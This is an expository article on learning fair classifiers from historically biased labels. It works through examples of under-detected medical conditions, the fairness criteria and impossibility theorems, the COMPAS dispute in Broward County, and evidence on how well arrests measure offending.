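# Base rate differences and learning fair classifiers from historically biased training data

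## Groups, labels and base rates

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes. For example, it might sort loan applicants into likely payers and likely defaulters, or patients into ill and healthy. Computers can learn such rules from records of past cases, and police forces, courts, welfare offices, hospitals and employers use them to help decide whom to stop, release, investigate, treat or hire. Fairness becomes a concern when these decisions affect protected groups differently. A protected group is one defined by a trait, such as race, sex or nationality, that raises concerns about unfair treatment.

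Past records often differ between such groups, for example in arrests or diagnoses per head. The gap may reflect a real difference in crime or illness, or it may come from how people recorded them, for instance because police patrolled one neighbourhood more heavily. Often both contribute, and a learning algorithm cannot separate them from the records alone.

### How a classifier learns

A clinic might use a classifier to choose which patients to call in for a blood test. For each past patient, it would have features X (age, symptoms, prescriptions, postcode) and a recorded label Y, which is 1 if the patient's file contains a diagnosis and 0 if it does not. Cases with label 1 are called positives. A positive prediction is good for a patient who is ill because it leads to a test, but in policing, where the positives are usually arrests, a positive prediction is bad for the person. *Classification*,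 a chapter of the fairness textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, warns that this change in meaning often causes confusion.

Training searches a family of rules for the one that makes the fewest errors on the past cases. An error is a case where the prediction, written Ŷ, differs from the label Y. Many methods first estimate a score, P(Y = 1 | X = x), which is the share of positives among people with features x. They then predict 1 for everyone whose score is above a threshold. If a missed positive and a false alarm are equally bad, the best threshold is one half, because when more than half of the people with features x are positive, predicting 1 for all of them produces fewer errors than predicting 0. A clinic that considers a missed illness worse than an unnecessary blood test would set the threshold lower.

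The features may include the protected group, written A. Leaving A out may have little effect, because other features can reveal it. A postcode is the usual example of such a proxy, but many weak proxies together can also reveal A. *Classification* describes a browsing history in which each site visited correlates only slightly with the user's sex, but the whole history allows a fairly accurate guess.

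All of this concerns Y, but the clinic cares about the true outcome, Y*, which is whether the patient is ill. Y and Y* differ in other settings too. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, point out that a judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, while the data show only whether the authorities recorded one. A university wants students who will succeed, but has to use a measure such as graduation within six years. In each case, training minimises errors against Y and does not use Y*.

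### Two explanations for one gap

A group's base rate is its share of positives. There are really two of these: the true base rate, P(Y* = 1 | A = a), and the recorded base rate, P(Y = 1 | A = a). Suppose that no healthy patient has a diagnosis on file, so that the records err only by omission, and call the share of ill people with a diagnosis the detection rate. Then:

recorded base rate = detection rate × true base rate

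Suppose the clinic's files show the illness in 12% of Group 1 and 6% of Group 2. The illness may be equally common in both groups, at 20%, with doctors detecting it in 60% of ill people in Group 1 but only 30% in Group 2. Per 1,000 people in each group, that gives 120 diagnoses out of 200 ill people in Group 1 and 60 out of 200 in Group 2. Or doctors may detect 60% of cases in both groups, and the illness may be half as common in Group 2, at 10%. That gives 120 diagnoses out of 200 ill people and 60 out of 100, so the files would look the same. A mixture of the two is also possible, since a true rate of 15% in Group 2 with 40% detection also yields 6%. More files of the same kind would make the 12% and 6% figures more precise but wouldn't distinguish between these explanations.

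Features alone can't show whether a group has fewer recorded cases because the condition is rarer or because it is detected less often. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, studied this problem for conditions such as intimate partner violence, where clinicians identify an estimated 25% of true cases and the share varies by race. They write the probability that a person with features x in group a is recorded as having the condition as the true probability given x times the detection rate of group a. Doubling one factor and halving the other leaves the product unchanged, so the data can't determine either one. They assume that people with the same features are equally likely to have the condition whichever group they belong to, which lets their method recover the ratio of the two groups' true base rates, but not the rates themselves.

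The method's results depend heavily on that assumption. Suppose Groups 1 and 2 at the clinic have the same mix of features. The method will then estimate that the illness is equally common in both and that detection differs, because the assumption rules out the possibility that the same symptoms mean half the risk in Group 2. Shanmugam and Pierson offer a test for violations, which compares their model's fit with that of an unrestricted model. The test would not catch this violation, because a constant twofold difference in risk fits the files exactly as well as a constant twofold difference in detection.

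Tracking the records over time may not help either. In *Fundamental Lack of Information in Observed Disease and Hospitalization Data*, Mielke and Christiansen (2023) proved that, for a standard family of epidemic models, even constant under-reporting can be impossible to detect from observed cases over time. Finding the true number of cases requires outside evidence, such as antibody tests on blood donors or on a large random sample of the population.

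*The Label Is Not the Disease*, by Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), compared the medical records of 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, with blood tests that the study gave every participant at enrolment, whether or not a doctor had seen a need. The condition was missing from the records of 19% of people with blood values in the diabetes range, 32% of those in the chronic kidney disease range and 62% of those in the anaemia range. Detection also differed by group. Among participants with anaemia-range values, 57% of non-white participants already had a record of anaemia, compared with 36% of white participants. If anaemia were equally common in both groups, the records would make it look more than one and a half times as common among non-white people. A single blood value is not a diagnosis, though. Among participants with anaemia-range values who still had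 no record of anaemia when the study measured them again some years later, only 26% remained in that range.

So far the files have included everyone, and only the labels have been wrong. Label bias occurs when labels are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group. People can also be missing from the files. If 100 of Group 2's 200 ill people never visit the clinic, the files hold 100 positives among 900 people, a recorded base rate of 11% instead of 20%. This is under-representation of one group's positives. It is a form of selection bias, the general name for data in which entry depends on group, outcome or both. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) models label bias and under-representation as separate processes, one that flips labels and one that discards people, but both make a group's recorded base rate lower than its true one. The effect on a trained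 system can be hard to tell from that of a real difference. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024) reports experiments on algorithms that flag unusual cases, in which removing some of one group's positives and giving that group a truly lower base rate produced similar unfair results.

### What missed cases do to a score

Missed cases shift the scores in a way that a short formula captures. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, considered data in which every recorded positive is genuine but some positives have no label. If the recorded positives are a random sample of all positives, with detection rate c, then:

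P(Y = 1 | x) = c × P(Y* = 1 | x)

A patient has a diagnosis on file only if the patient is ill and a doctor detected the illness. An ill patient's chance of detection is c whatever the features, so the probability of a diagnosis on file is c times the probability of illness. If a patient's true probability of illness is 0.7 and the detection rate in the patient's group is 0.6, a perfectly trained model gives a score of 0.42. That is below the threshold of one half, so the clinic does not call the patient in, although the patient is more likely than not to be ill. To cross the threshold, this patient would need a true probability above 0.83.

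If the detection rate c is the same for everyone, the scores are all too low by the same factor, so their order is still right. Elkan and Noto correct for the shortfall by lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.5c, which is 0.3 here. They also estimate c from the records, as the average score of known positives. This estimate solves the puzzle about Groups 1 and 2 only if the features of those known positives leave no doubt that they are positive, and symptoms usually leave some doubt.

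When detection rates differ between groups, the scores can also rank patients in the wrong order. In the earlier case, doctors detect 60% of the illness in Group 1 and 30% in Group 2. If the features reveal the group, a Group 2 patient with a 0.8 probability of illness scores 0.24, while a Group 1 patient with a 0.5 probability scores 0.30. A clinic that can run only a fixed number of tests and works down the list would test the Group 1 patient first, even though the Group 2 patient is more likely to be ill. No score in Group 2 can exceed 0.3, so at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags nobody in that group, however likely they are to be ill.

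Detection is seldom random within a group, either. Jeong and colleagues ranked participants with diabetes-range blood values by how likely they were to have been diagnosed, given their earlier records. The share with a recorded diagnosis rose from 20% in the lowest tenth to 98% in the highest. They also trained models on the same features to predict either recorded diagnoses or blood test results, then used each model to choose which 10% of undiagnosed people to test. The models that had learned from diagnoses found only about three-quarters as many people with blood values in a disease range as the models that had learned from blood tests.

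### Criteria for comparing groups

The standard fairness criteria compare a classifier's results across groups. Two of them need error rates. The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of positives that the classifier recognises. The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of negatives that it wrongly flags. For any two groups a and b:

- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b). The classifier flags equal shares of each group.
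- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b). True positive rates are equal.
- Equalized odds: equal opportunity holds, and so does P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b). Both error rates are equal.
- Predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b). A positive prediction is correct equally often.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds, and raised two objections to demographic parity. A firm could satisfy demographic parity by hiring carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it hired the same percentage of applicants from each. Demographic parity also rules out a perfectly accurate classifier when the outcome is more common in one group.

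Here are the results of one classifier at the clinic, counted against the diagnoses on file:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis on file, flagged | 60 | 30 |
| Diagnosis on file, not flagged | 60 | 30 |
| No diagnosis, flagged | 88 | 94 |
| No diagnosis, not flagged | 792 | 846 |
| Share flagged | 14.8% | 12.4% |
| True positive rate | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
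| Positive predictions that are correct | 41% | 24% |

The classifier satisfies equalized odds, and therefore equal opportunity, and fails the other two criteria. (That equalized odds and predictive parity part ways when base rates differ is no accident, and the dispute over the COMPAS risk score in Broward County turned on it.)

But these figures count diagnoses. Suppose the classifier also flags half of the ill people whom doctors missed. If the groups have the same rate of illness and differ only in detection, doctors missed 80 ill people in Group 1 and 140 in Group 2. Then 40 of the 88 apparent false alarms in Group 1 are correct, as are 70 of the 94 in Group 2. The real false positive rates are 6% in Group 1 and 3% in Group 2. Positive predictions are correct 68% of the time in Group 1 and 81% in Group 2, the reverse of the order in the table. If Group 2 really has half the rate of illness,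 its false positive rate is about 8%, against 6% in Group 1, and its positive predictions are correct only 40% of the time. An auditor who had only the files would report equalized odds in both cases.

### Two assumptions about the records

We cannot tell from the records which explanation is correct, so anyone who applies a fairness criterion has to make an assumption about this. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) describe two opposed assumptions that they found, mostly unstated, in earlier work. "What you see is what you get" holds that the records reflect people essentially as they are. "We're all equal" holds that the groups are essentially alike, so a recorded gap comes from measurement. Yeom and Tschantz formalize these as Y* = Y and Y* statistically independent of A, respectively.

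Friedler and colleagues use college admissions as their running example. An admissions office adopts the first view if it takes test scores and school grades as a sound measure of ability, and the second if it attributes group gaps in the scores to culturally loaded questions. They also allow another reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups do differ at the time of the decision, but for reasons outside anyone's control, such as the quality of the local school, and the office chooses to treat them as if they did not. The mathematics is the same under this reading, but the claim is very different because no better measurement could refute it.

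The appropriate criterion depends on which assumption is made. Yeom and Tschantz object to a classifier whose gap between groups is larger than the gap in the true outcome. If the groups are truly alike, no gap is permitted, which amounts to demographic parity. If the records are accurate, equalized odds is enough, because when groups have the same error rates, the gap in shares flagged equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates, and that difference cannot exceed one. In the table, the gap in shares flagged is 6 points × 0.4, or 2.4 points. Predictive parity does not limit the gap in this way. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) likewise reports experiments in which the label was mismeasured and only criteria that don't use the label, such as demographic parity, could control the bias.

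Neither assumption fits every case. If the clinic's doctors detect 60% of cases in both groups and illness is half as common in Group 2, both assumptions are false, because the records understate illness in both groups and the groups do differ. Yeom and Tschantz think neither assumption is likely to hold exactly in practice, and they propose a family of intermediate ones with an adjustable amount of bias. The wrong assumption can harm either group. Trusting biased records passes their bias on to the classifier. If the groups do differ, forcing equal results means that members of the group that is better at the task get worse decisions than less able members of the other group, as Friedler and colleagues note. Reweighting or relabelling training data until the recorded gap closes carries the same risk.

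People seem to reason similarly without this formalism. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, recruited largely through university and data science networks, to rate hypothetical cancer detection systems that were more accurate for one race than another. Participants accepted the difference more readily when they attributed it to the difficulty of the task than when they blamed skewed data collection.

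## COMPAS in Broward County: unequal base rates and error rates

COMPAS is a commercial system that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), bases the scores on more than 100 factors, including age, sex and criminal history, but not race. Courts in Broward County, Florida, have used the scores mainly to decide whom to hold in jail before trial. Here, a positive is a defendant who is arrested again within two years of being scored, and a positive prediction is bad for the defendant.

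In *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Within a year, several researchers had explained how both claims could be true of the same data.

### What ProPublica measured

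ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* covers 11,757 people whom the county scored before trial in 2013 and 2014, out of 18,610 whose scores the county sheriff's office provided. ProPublica matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth, then looked for a new arrest within two years, ignoring traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. In a random check of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong.

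The error rates are based on 7,214 people. A positive prediction here means a COMPAS score of 5 or more, which is labeled medium or high risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, score 5–10 | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, score 1–4 | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, score 5–10 | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, score 1–4 | 990 | 1,139 |
| Recorded base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
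| False negative rate (positives missed) | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictions that are correct | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. The opposite error, a low score for someone with a new arrest, was more common for white defendants. In a regression that adjusted for the number of earlier offences, age, sex, the current charge and later arrest, Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to score above "low".

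Northpointe objected to the choice of measure. Its researchers pointed to predictive parity, which roughly holds in the last row of the table, at 63% and 59%. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, also found similar rates among defendants with the same score. Of those who scored seven, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants were arrested again. A score is called calibrated when the same number means the same recorded risk in each group.

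Much of the disagreement arises because judges and defendants have reason to care about different measures. A judge sees a score without knowing what the defendant will do, so the judge wants to know how often a high score proves correct. A defendant who will not commit another crime has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

Calibration also does not rule out discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a county where 20% of each race reoffends and the court detains anyone whose risk score is above 30%. The scoring system uses individual information to give Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores that information for white defendants and gives them all 20%. Every score is accurate on average, so the system is calibrated, but the court detains the Black defendants scored at 40% and no white defendants. The researchers knew of no evidence that any developer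 had done this deliberately, but carelessness could have a similar effect.

### Chouldechova's identity

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that a classifier with predictive parity must have unequal error rates when base rates differ. The proof needs only the four counts in the table. For a group of N people with recorded base rate p, FNR is the false negative rate, FPR is the false positive rate, and PPV (positive predictive value, or precision) is the share of positive predictions that are correct.

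The group has pN positives, and the classifier flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones; at a precision of 0.60, for example, that is 0.40/0.60, or two false alarms for every three correct flags. Multiplying gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the (1 − p)N negatives gives the rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a precision of 0.60 and a miss rate of 0.35 in both groups, and the groups have base rates of 51% and 39%, as in Broward County.

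- At 51%, FPR = 0.51/0.49 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.65, or about 45%.
- At 39%, FPR = 0.39/0.61 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.65, or about 28%.

Per 1,000 people, the group with the higher base rate has more positives (510 against 390), so it gets more correct flags and, at equal precision, more false alarms (221 against 169). Those false alarms are also spread over fewer negatives (490 against 610), which raises the group's false positive rate further. The calculation uses no information about race or how the score works.

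The unequal base rates made some imbalance in error rates unavoidable, but not the particular one that ProPublica found, because the identity does not fix the size of the gap or how it divides between false positives and false negatives. COMPAS missed 48% of white defendants who were arrested again and only 28% of Black ones. If it had missed 28% of both groups with its precision unchanged, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 32% instead of 23%.

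Chouldechova works through a designer's options for which quantity to leave unequal. If precision were kept equal and the Black false positive rate were lowered to match the white one, the tool would miss around 70% of the Black defendants with a new arrest. At least in some cases, she prefers to equalise both error rates and let precision differ, which a court could do by setting a different cutoff for each group. In the worked example, if both groups had a miss rate of 35% and a false positive rate of 36%, a positive prediction would be correct 65% of the time in one group and 54% in the other.

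She also calculated how unequal error rates affect punishment. If a high score adds a fixed penalty, the average gap in punishment between the two groups' non-reoffenders is that penalty times the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and a one-year penalty, Black defendants with no new arrest would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants with no new arrest.

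### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Chouldechova's result concerns a yes-or-no prediction at a single cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They ask for three things:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with score v, a share v are positives.
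- Balance for the negative class: negatives have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: positives have the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof starts from calibration, which makes the scores in a group add up to the number of positives in it, so the average score equals the base rate p. Let x be the average score of negatives and y that of positives. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, so x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs, that is possible only when y = 1 and x = 0, which means every positive scores 1 and every negative scores 0, a perfect prediction. If p is the same, both groups give the same equation and all three conditions can hold. For example, giving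 everyone the base rate as their score meets all three, though it does not distinguish between people.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can approximately meet the three conditions only if prediction is approximately perfect or base rates are approximately equal. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so it applies to judges who estimate risk themselves as well as to software.

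### Recorded base rates and true ones

Both results hold for any set of labels, whatever their source, so they cannot show whether 51% and 39% are the true rates of reoffending.

As with the clinic's diagnoses, unequal detection could account for the whole gap. Suppose 60% of each group commits another crime, and police catch 85% of the reoffenders in one group and 65% in the other, without arresting anyone innocent. The recorded base rates are then 51% and 39%, although the true ones are equal. Suppose also that the classifier from the worked example flags uncaught reoffenders as often as caught ones. Measured against actual crimes, its false positive rate is 41% in the more heavily policed group and 8% in the other, and its positive predictions are correct 71% and 92% of the time, respectively. The classifier would be far harsher on the more heavily policed group even though it satisfies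 predictive parity on the recorded data.

Chouldechova's identity holds for both recorded and true quantities, but only the recorded ones are available. Chouldechova calls this a key limitation of her analysis, because tests of fairness on such data may mislead if police catch offenders in the two groups at different rates.

The Broward data also contain a sampling error, which *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified. ProPublica required two years of follow-up for people without a new arrest but not for people with one. Someone followed for only 18 months was therefore included if they were arrested again and left out if they were not. This inflates the recorded base rates, so 51% and 39% are too high even as two-year arrest rates.

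### The cost of equal error rates

Corbett-Davies and colleagues considered what a court would give up by equalising error rates. In their model, detaining someone prevents a violent crime with a probability equal to that person's risk, and each detention has a fixed cost c. Detention is worthwhile exactly when the risk is above c, whatever the person's race, so the best rule uses one threshold for everyone.

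Equalizing false positive rates generally requires a different threshold for each group. If the number of detainees is fixed, the court has to release some Black defendants above the common threshold and detain an equal number of white defendants below it. Each exchange replaces a riskier detainee with a less risky one.

"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" estimated how fairness requirements would affect violent crime, using ProPublica's data on 3,377 Black and white defendants. The label was arrest for a violent crime within two years. The analysis used a new risk model, trained without race as an input, because it predicted slightly better than COMPAS. Every rule compared detained 30% of defendants, and the baseline applied a single risk threshold to everyone. Compared with that baseline, requiring equal false positive rates raised violent crime among released defendants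 by an estimated 7%, and 14% of the detainees were people the baseline would have released. Requiring demographic parity raised violent crime by an estimated 9%, and the baseline would have released 17% of the detainees. A milder requirement, equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of earlier convictions, raised violent crime by an estimated 4%.

The increases are relative, so for every 100 violent reoffenders released under the single threshold, equal false positive rates would release about 107. The single threshold also harms the people it detains. It detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those with no later violent arrest, it detains 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

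The researchers do not claim that safety should always take priority. But they note that a court with race-specific thresholds might release a Black defendant and detain an equally risky white one, and that US courts would probably apply their strictest standard of constitutional review to such a rule. They also mention ways to reduce wrongful detention without separate thresholds, such as collecting better data, raising the threshold for everyone or replacing jail with supervision.

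The conflict could remain even if base rates were equal. If two groups have the same average risk but one has more people at the extremes, a court that uses a single threshold will detain more of that group and give it a higher false positive rate. Under Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, a score can satisfy all three of their conditions when base rates are equal, but it might not be the most accurate score.

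### The reply that the cost counts arrests

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that the 7% figure overstates the loss to society because it is an estimate of violent arrests, not violent crimes. If police are more likely to arrest a Black offender than a white one for the same conduct, arrest data overstate the relative risk of Black defendants. A threshold based on those data would then detain some Black defendants who are less dangerous than white defendants it releases. Setting different thresholds for Black and white defendants could increase arrests among released defendants without increasing crime, and might even reduce crime.

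This is a sound objection to reading the 7% as a count of crimes, but its strength depends on the size of the bias. On Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's account, a constraint involves no tradeoff if it corrects for no more than the actual bias in arrests, but they accept that it could overcorrect. The 7% also concerns arrests for violent crime, where Corbett-Davies and colleagues expected less bias than in arrests for minor offences.

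One of the two empirical studies in their article is meant to show that race causes higher COMPAS scores and that models then make the bias worse. It uses 60,789 scores from Broward County, about a third each for the risk of reoffending, violence and failing to appear in court. The outcome is the COMPAS score, not whether the person was arrested again.

They estimated the effect of race in three ways. One gives more weight to people whose characteristics are rare in their group, so that Black and other defendants resemble each other on average. Another pairs Black defendants with similar defendants who are not Black and compares their scores. The third, a causal forest, uses many decision trees to sort defendants into sets of similar people and compares scores within each set. The estimates ran from 0.12 to 0.19, which they interpret as scores 12% to 19% higher for Black defendants than for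 otherwise similar defendants.

All three methods can adjust only for variables that are in the data. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that they held criminal history constant, but the variables they list include no count of earlier arrests or convictions. The closest are legal and custody status, such as being on probation. Criminal history is a major input to COMPAS, and Black defendants in Broward County more often had earlier arrests, so some or all of the estimated effect could be due to criminal history. The older regressions are better evidence because they adjusted for earlier offences. ProPublica's still found a gap. In Chouldechova's analysis of defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the charge.

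### Does the model amplify the bias?

The claim of amplification comes from a logistic regression, not from the causal methods. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained this standard statistical classifier to predict whether COMPAS had given each person a high score. Black defendants had high scores 2.07 times as often as other defendants in the data, and 2.66 times as often in the regression's predictions. They attribute about a fifth of the resulting disparity to the model and the rest to the data.

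This compares COMPAS's scores with an imitation of those scores. It cannot show that COMPAS amplified a bias in arrest records, because the comparison doesn't include arrests.

A model can widen the gap between groups without adding any bias. Suppose 60% of people with one set of features get high scores, and 20% of people with another set do. Half of Group 1 and a fifth of Group 2 have the first set, and the rest have the second. High scores then go to 40% of Group 1 and 28% of Group 2, a ratio of 1.4. A classifier perfectly trained to predict high scores, with a threshold of one half, flags everyone with the first set of features and nobody else. It therefore flags 50% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2, a ratio of 2.5. The threshold alone widens the gap, and would do so even if every label were correct.

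In ProPublica's data, COMPAS gave medium or high scores to 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants, a gap of 24 points, while the gap in new arrests was 12 points. If the arrest records were accurate, Yeom and Tschantz's objection to a classifier whose gap between groups exceeds the gap in the true outcome would apply here. The extra flags matter to the people who receive them, but applying a threshold to risk scores can also produce a wider gap, so the doubling does not show a separate racial bias in the model.

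The other empirical study imposed fairness constraints on the regression and checked its predictions against new arrests, using data corrected for ProPublica's cutoff error. Under demographic parity, the model that came closest to equal rates did so by labelling almost everyone low-risk (98% of Black defendants and 99% of others), including 421 of the 441 people in the test who had a new arrest.

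The results for the version constrained towards equalized odds look more favourable to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's argument. Its predictions matched the arrest records for 75.9% of people, compared with 76.5% for the unconstrained model. But it flagged only 219 people instead of 431, and the number of people with a new arrest whom it labelled low-risk rose from 151 to 261. Accuracy barely changed because fewer false alarms offset most of these additional misses. The test also did not hold the number of people flagged fixed, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues did with detainees so that a fairer rule could not gain or lose simply by detaining fewer people. Nor does it measure crimes that did not lead to an arrest, so it does not test the argument that a constraint brings predictions closer to actual offending.

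## Arrest records as a measure of crime

In this setting, a positive is an arrest or a traffic citation, and a positive prediction is bad for the person. How well arrest rates reflect offending depends on the detection rate, which is the share of offences that lead to an arrest. Researchers can estimate this rate with a second source of data on behaviour, such as a survey or a GPS log. The estimates vary widely between offences, and the group with the higher detection rate is not always the same.

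### Drugs and traffic

Buyers and sellers of marijuana have no reason to report each other, so police find most of these offences by looking for them. Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US*, compared police records with a national survey of drug use. The records came from the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), through which police agencies send the FBI details of each crime they know about. For each county, the researchers divided the recorded incidents of using, possessing or buying marijuana by an estimate of the number of days on which residents used it. They then compared the two racial groups:

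enforcement ratio = (incidents per day of use, Black residents) / (incidents per day of use, white residents)

A ratio of 1 means that police are equally likely to record a day of use by a member of either group. In 2017–2019, the ratio was above 2 in 1,494 of 2,083 counties (about 70%), including 734 where it was above 5. It was below 0.8 in only 38 counties.

Differences in how people buy the drug explain some of this. Among men aged 18 to 25 living above the poverty line, Black users reported buying on 10 days a month and white users on 7. Black users were also more likely to have bought in a public place (35% versus 20%) and from a stranger (30% versus 16%). When Butcher and colleagues replaced days of use with days of buying in public, the number of counties with a ratio above 2 fell to 574, and the number below 0.8 rose to 372.

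This matters for deciding whether police discriminate, but it doesn't make arrests an accurate label for drug use. If police treated everyone they saw the same but saw only what happened on the street, their records would still miss more of the drug use in a group that buys and smokes at home. Researchers have had a similar dispute about drug arrests in Seattle, where one study found that race-neutral factors could not explain the racial disparity and another attributed it to police concentrating on high-crime areas. Either explanation would make arrests a skewed measure of drug offending.

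Both groups under-report their drug use in the survey, and Black respondents may do so more, which would inflate the ratio. Butcher and colleagues judge that the likely under-reporting is too small to explain the disparities. They also had to assume that people of the same age, sex, race and poverty status use marijuana equally often in every county, because the survey data did not include respondents' locations. The pattern also appears for driving under the influence, where the enforcement rate was more than twice as high for Black people in 73% of counties with data.

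Phones can record speeding, which allows a cleaner comparison between behaviour and enforcement records. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal et al., 2025) matched location data from 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida to state records of speeding citations. At the same speed, drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely than white drivers to receive a citation. *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (Ford School of Public Policy, 2025), a university summary of the study, adds that the groups showed no discernible difference in speeding and that minority drivers paid fines 34% higher. Lyft drivers in one state may not be typical, but in this sample the recorded base rate of speeding differed by race without a corresponding difference in behaviour.

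### Violent crime

Researchers who test risk tools for racial bias often use arrests for violent crime rather than all arrests. Police have less discretion over whether to make an arrest for a violent offence, and the racial make-up of the people they arrest for such offences roughly matches victims' descriptions of offenders. Skeem and Lowenkamp, who took this approach in 2016, called arrests for violent crime the most unbiased criterion available.

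Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues examined this claim in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), using NIBRS records from 2007 to 2016. They limited the data to the 16 states that submitted all their crime data through the system in 2014, and to incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. The arrest rate here is the share of known incidents that led to an arrest.

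| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Arrest rate, white offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 67% | 73% |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 25% | 27% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 19% | 36% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 44% | 62% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 43% | 57% |

White offenders had higher arrest rates for every offence, by a wide margin for robbery and assault. One might expect the opposite from the drug and traffic figures.

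Much of the gap comes from where the crimes happened. Police made arrests in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black, and in 54% in the Nashville area, where 57% were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but pooling the two areas produces a gap of 15 percentage points. Memphis also accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan. Across the 16 states, the average gap within a state was 6 points for simple assault, less than half the overall gap. Some differences remained even within individual police agencies.

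Agencies with larger shares of Black offenders tended to have lower arrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Police may put less effort into solving less serious crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police after years of heavy policing and misconduct may be less willing to help them. NIBRS has too little information on cooperation to distinguish between these explanations. Differences in record-keeping could also contribute to the pattern, because an agency that fails to report incidents without an arrest will appear to have a high arrest rate.

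The researchers then tried to separate race from other circumstances. For each offence, they fitted a logistic regression that predicted arrest from the age, sex and race of victim and offender, weapons, injuries, location, police agency and other factors. The coefficient for a white offender was 0.24 for robbery, which means about 27% higher odds of arrest than for a Black offender in otherwise similar circumstances. The coefficients for the two kinds of assault were only 0.03 and 0.04, and those for rape and murder were not statistically significant.

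Even these small coefficients are hard to interpret. If a regression describes the data correctly, its coefficients should stay about the same when the mix of cases changes. The team tested this by refitting the model to resampled groups of incidents, and the race coefficient changed in size and sometimes in sign. It was typically positive when the victim was white, but weaker or negative when the victim was Black. It was strongly positive for middle-aged offenders and weak for young and old ones. A single estimate of the "effect of race on arrest" would therefore depend on which crimes were in the sample, which would make it a poor basis for correcting a risk tool.

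### Crimes that police never hear about

Police records leave out crimes that nobody reports. The National Crime Victimization Survey captures some of these by asking a representative sample of US households about crimes against them, including the offender's apparent race and whether police found out. In 2019, respondents said police knew of about two in five violent victimizations.

For the violent crimes covered by both arrest records and the victim survey, the racial make-up of offenders in the survey roughly matches that of people arrested. This suggests that Black and white offenders have a similar chance of arrest on average. But an average can hide large differences that cancel out, such as those between cities and between offences in the police records. The survey also relies on victims' memory and honesty, and can describe only offenders the victim saw.

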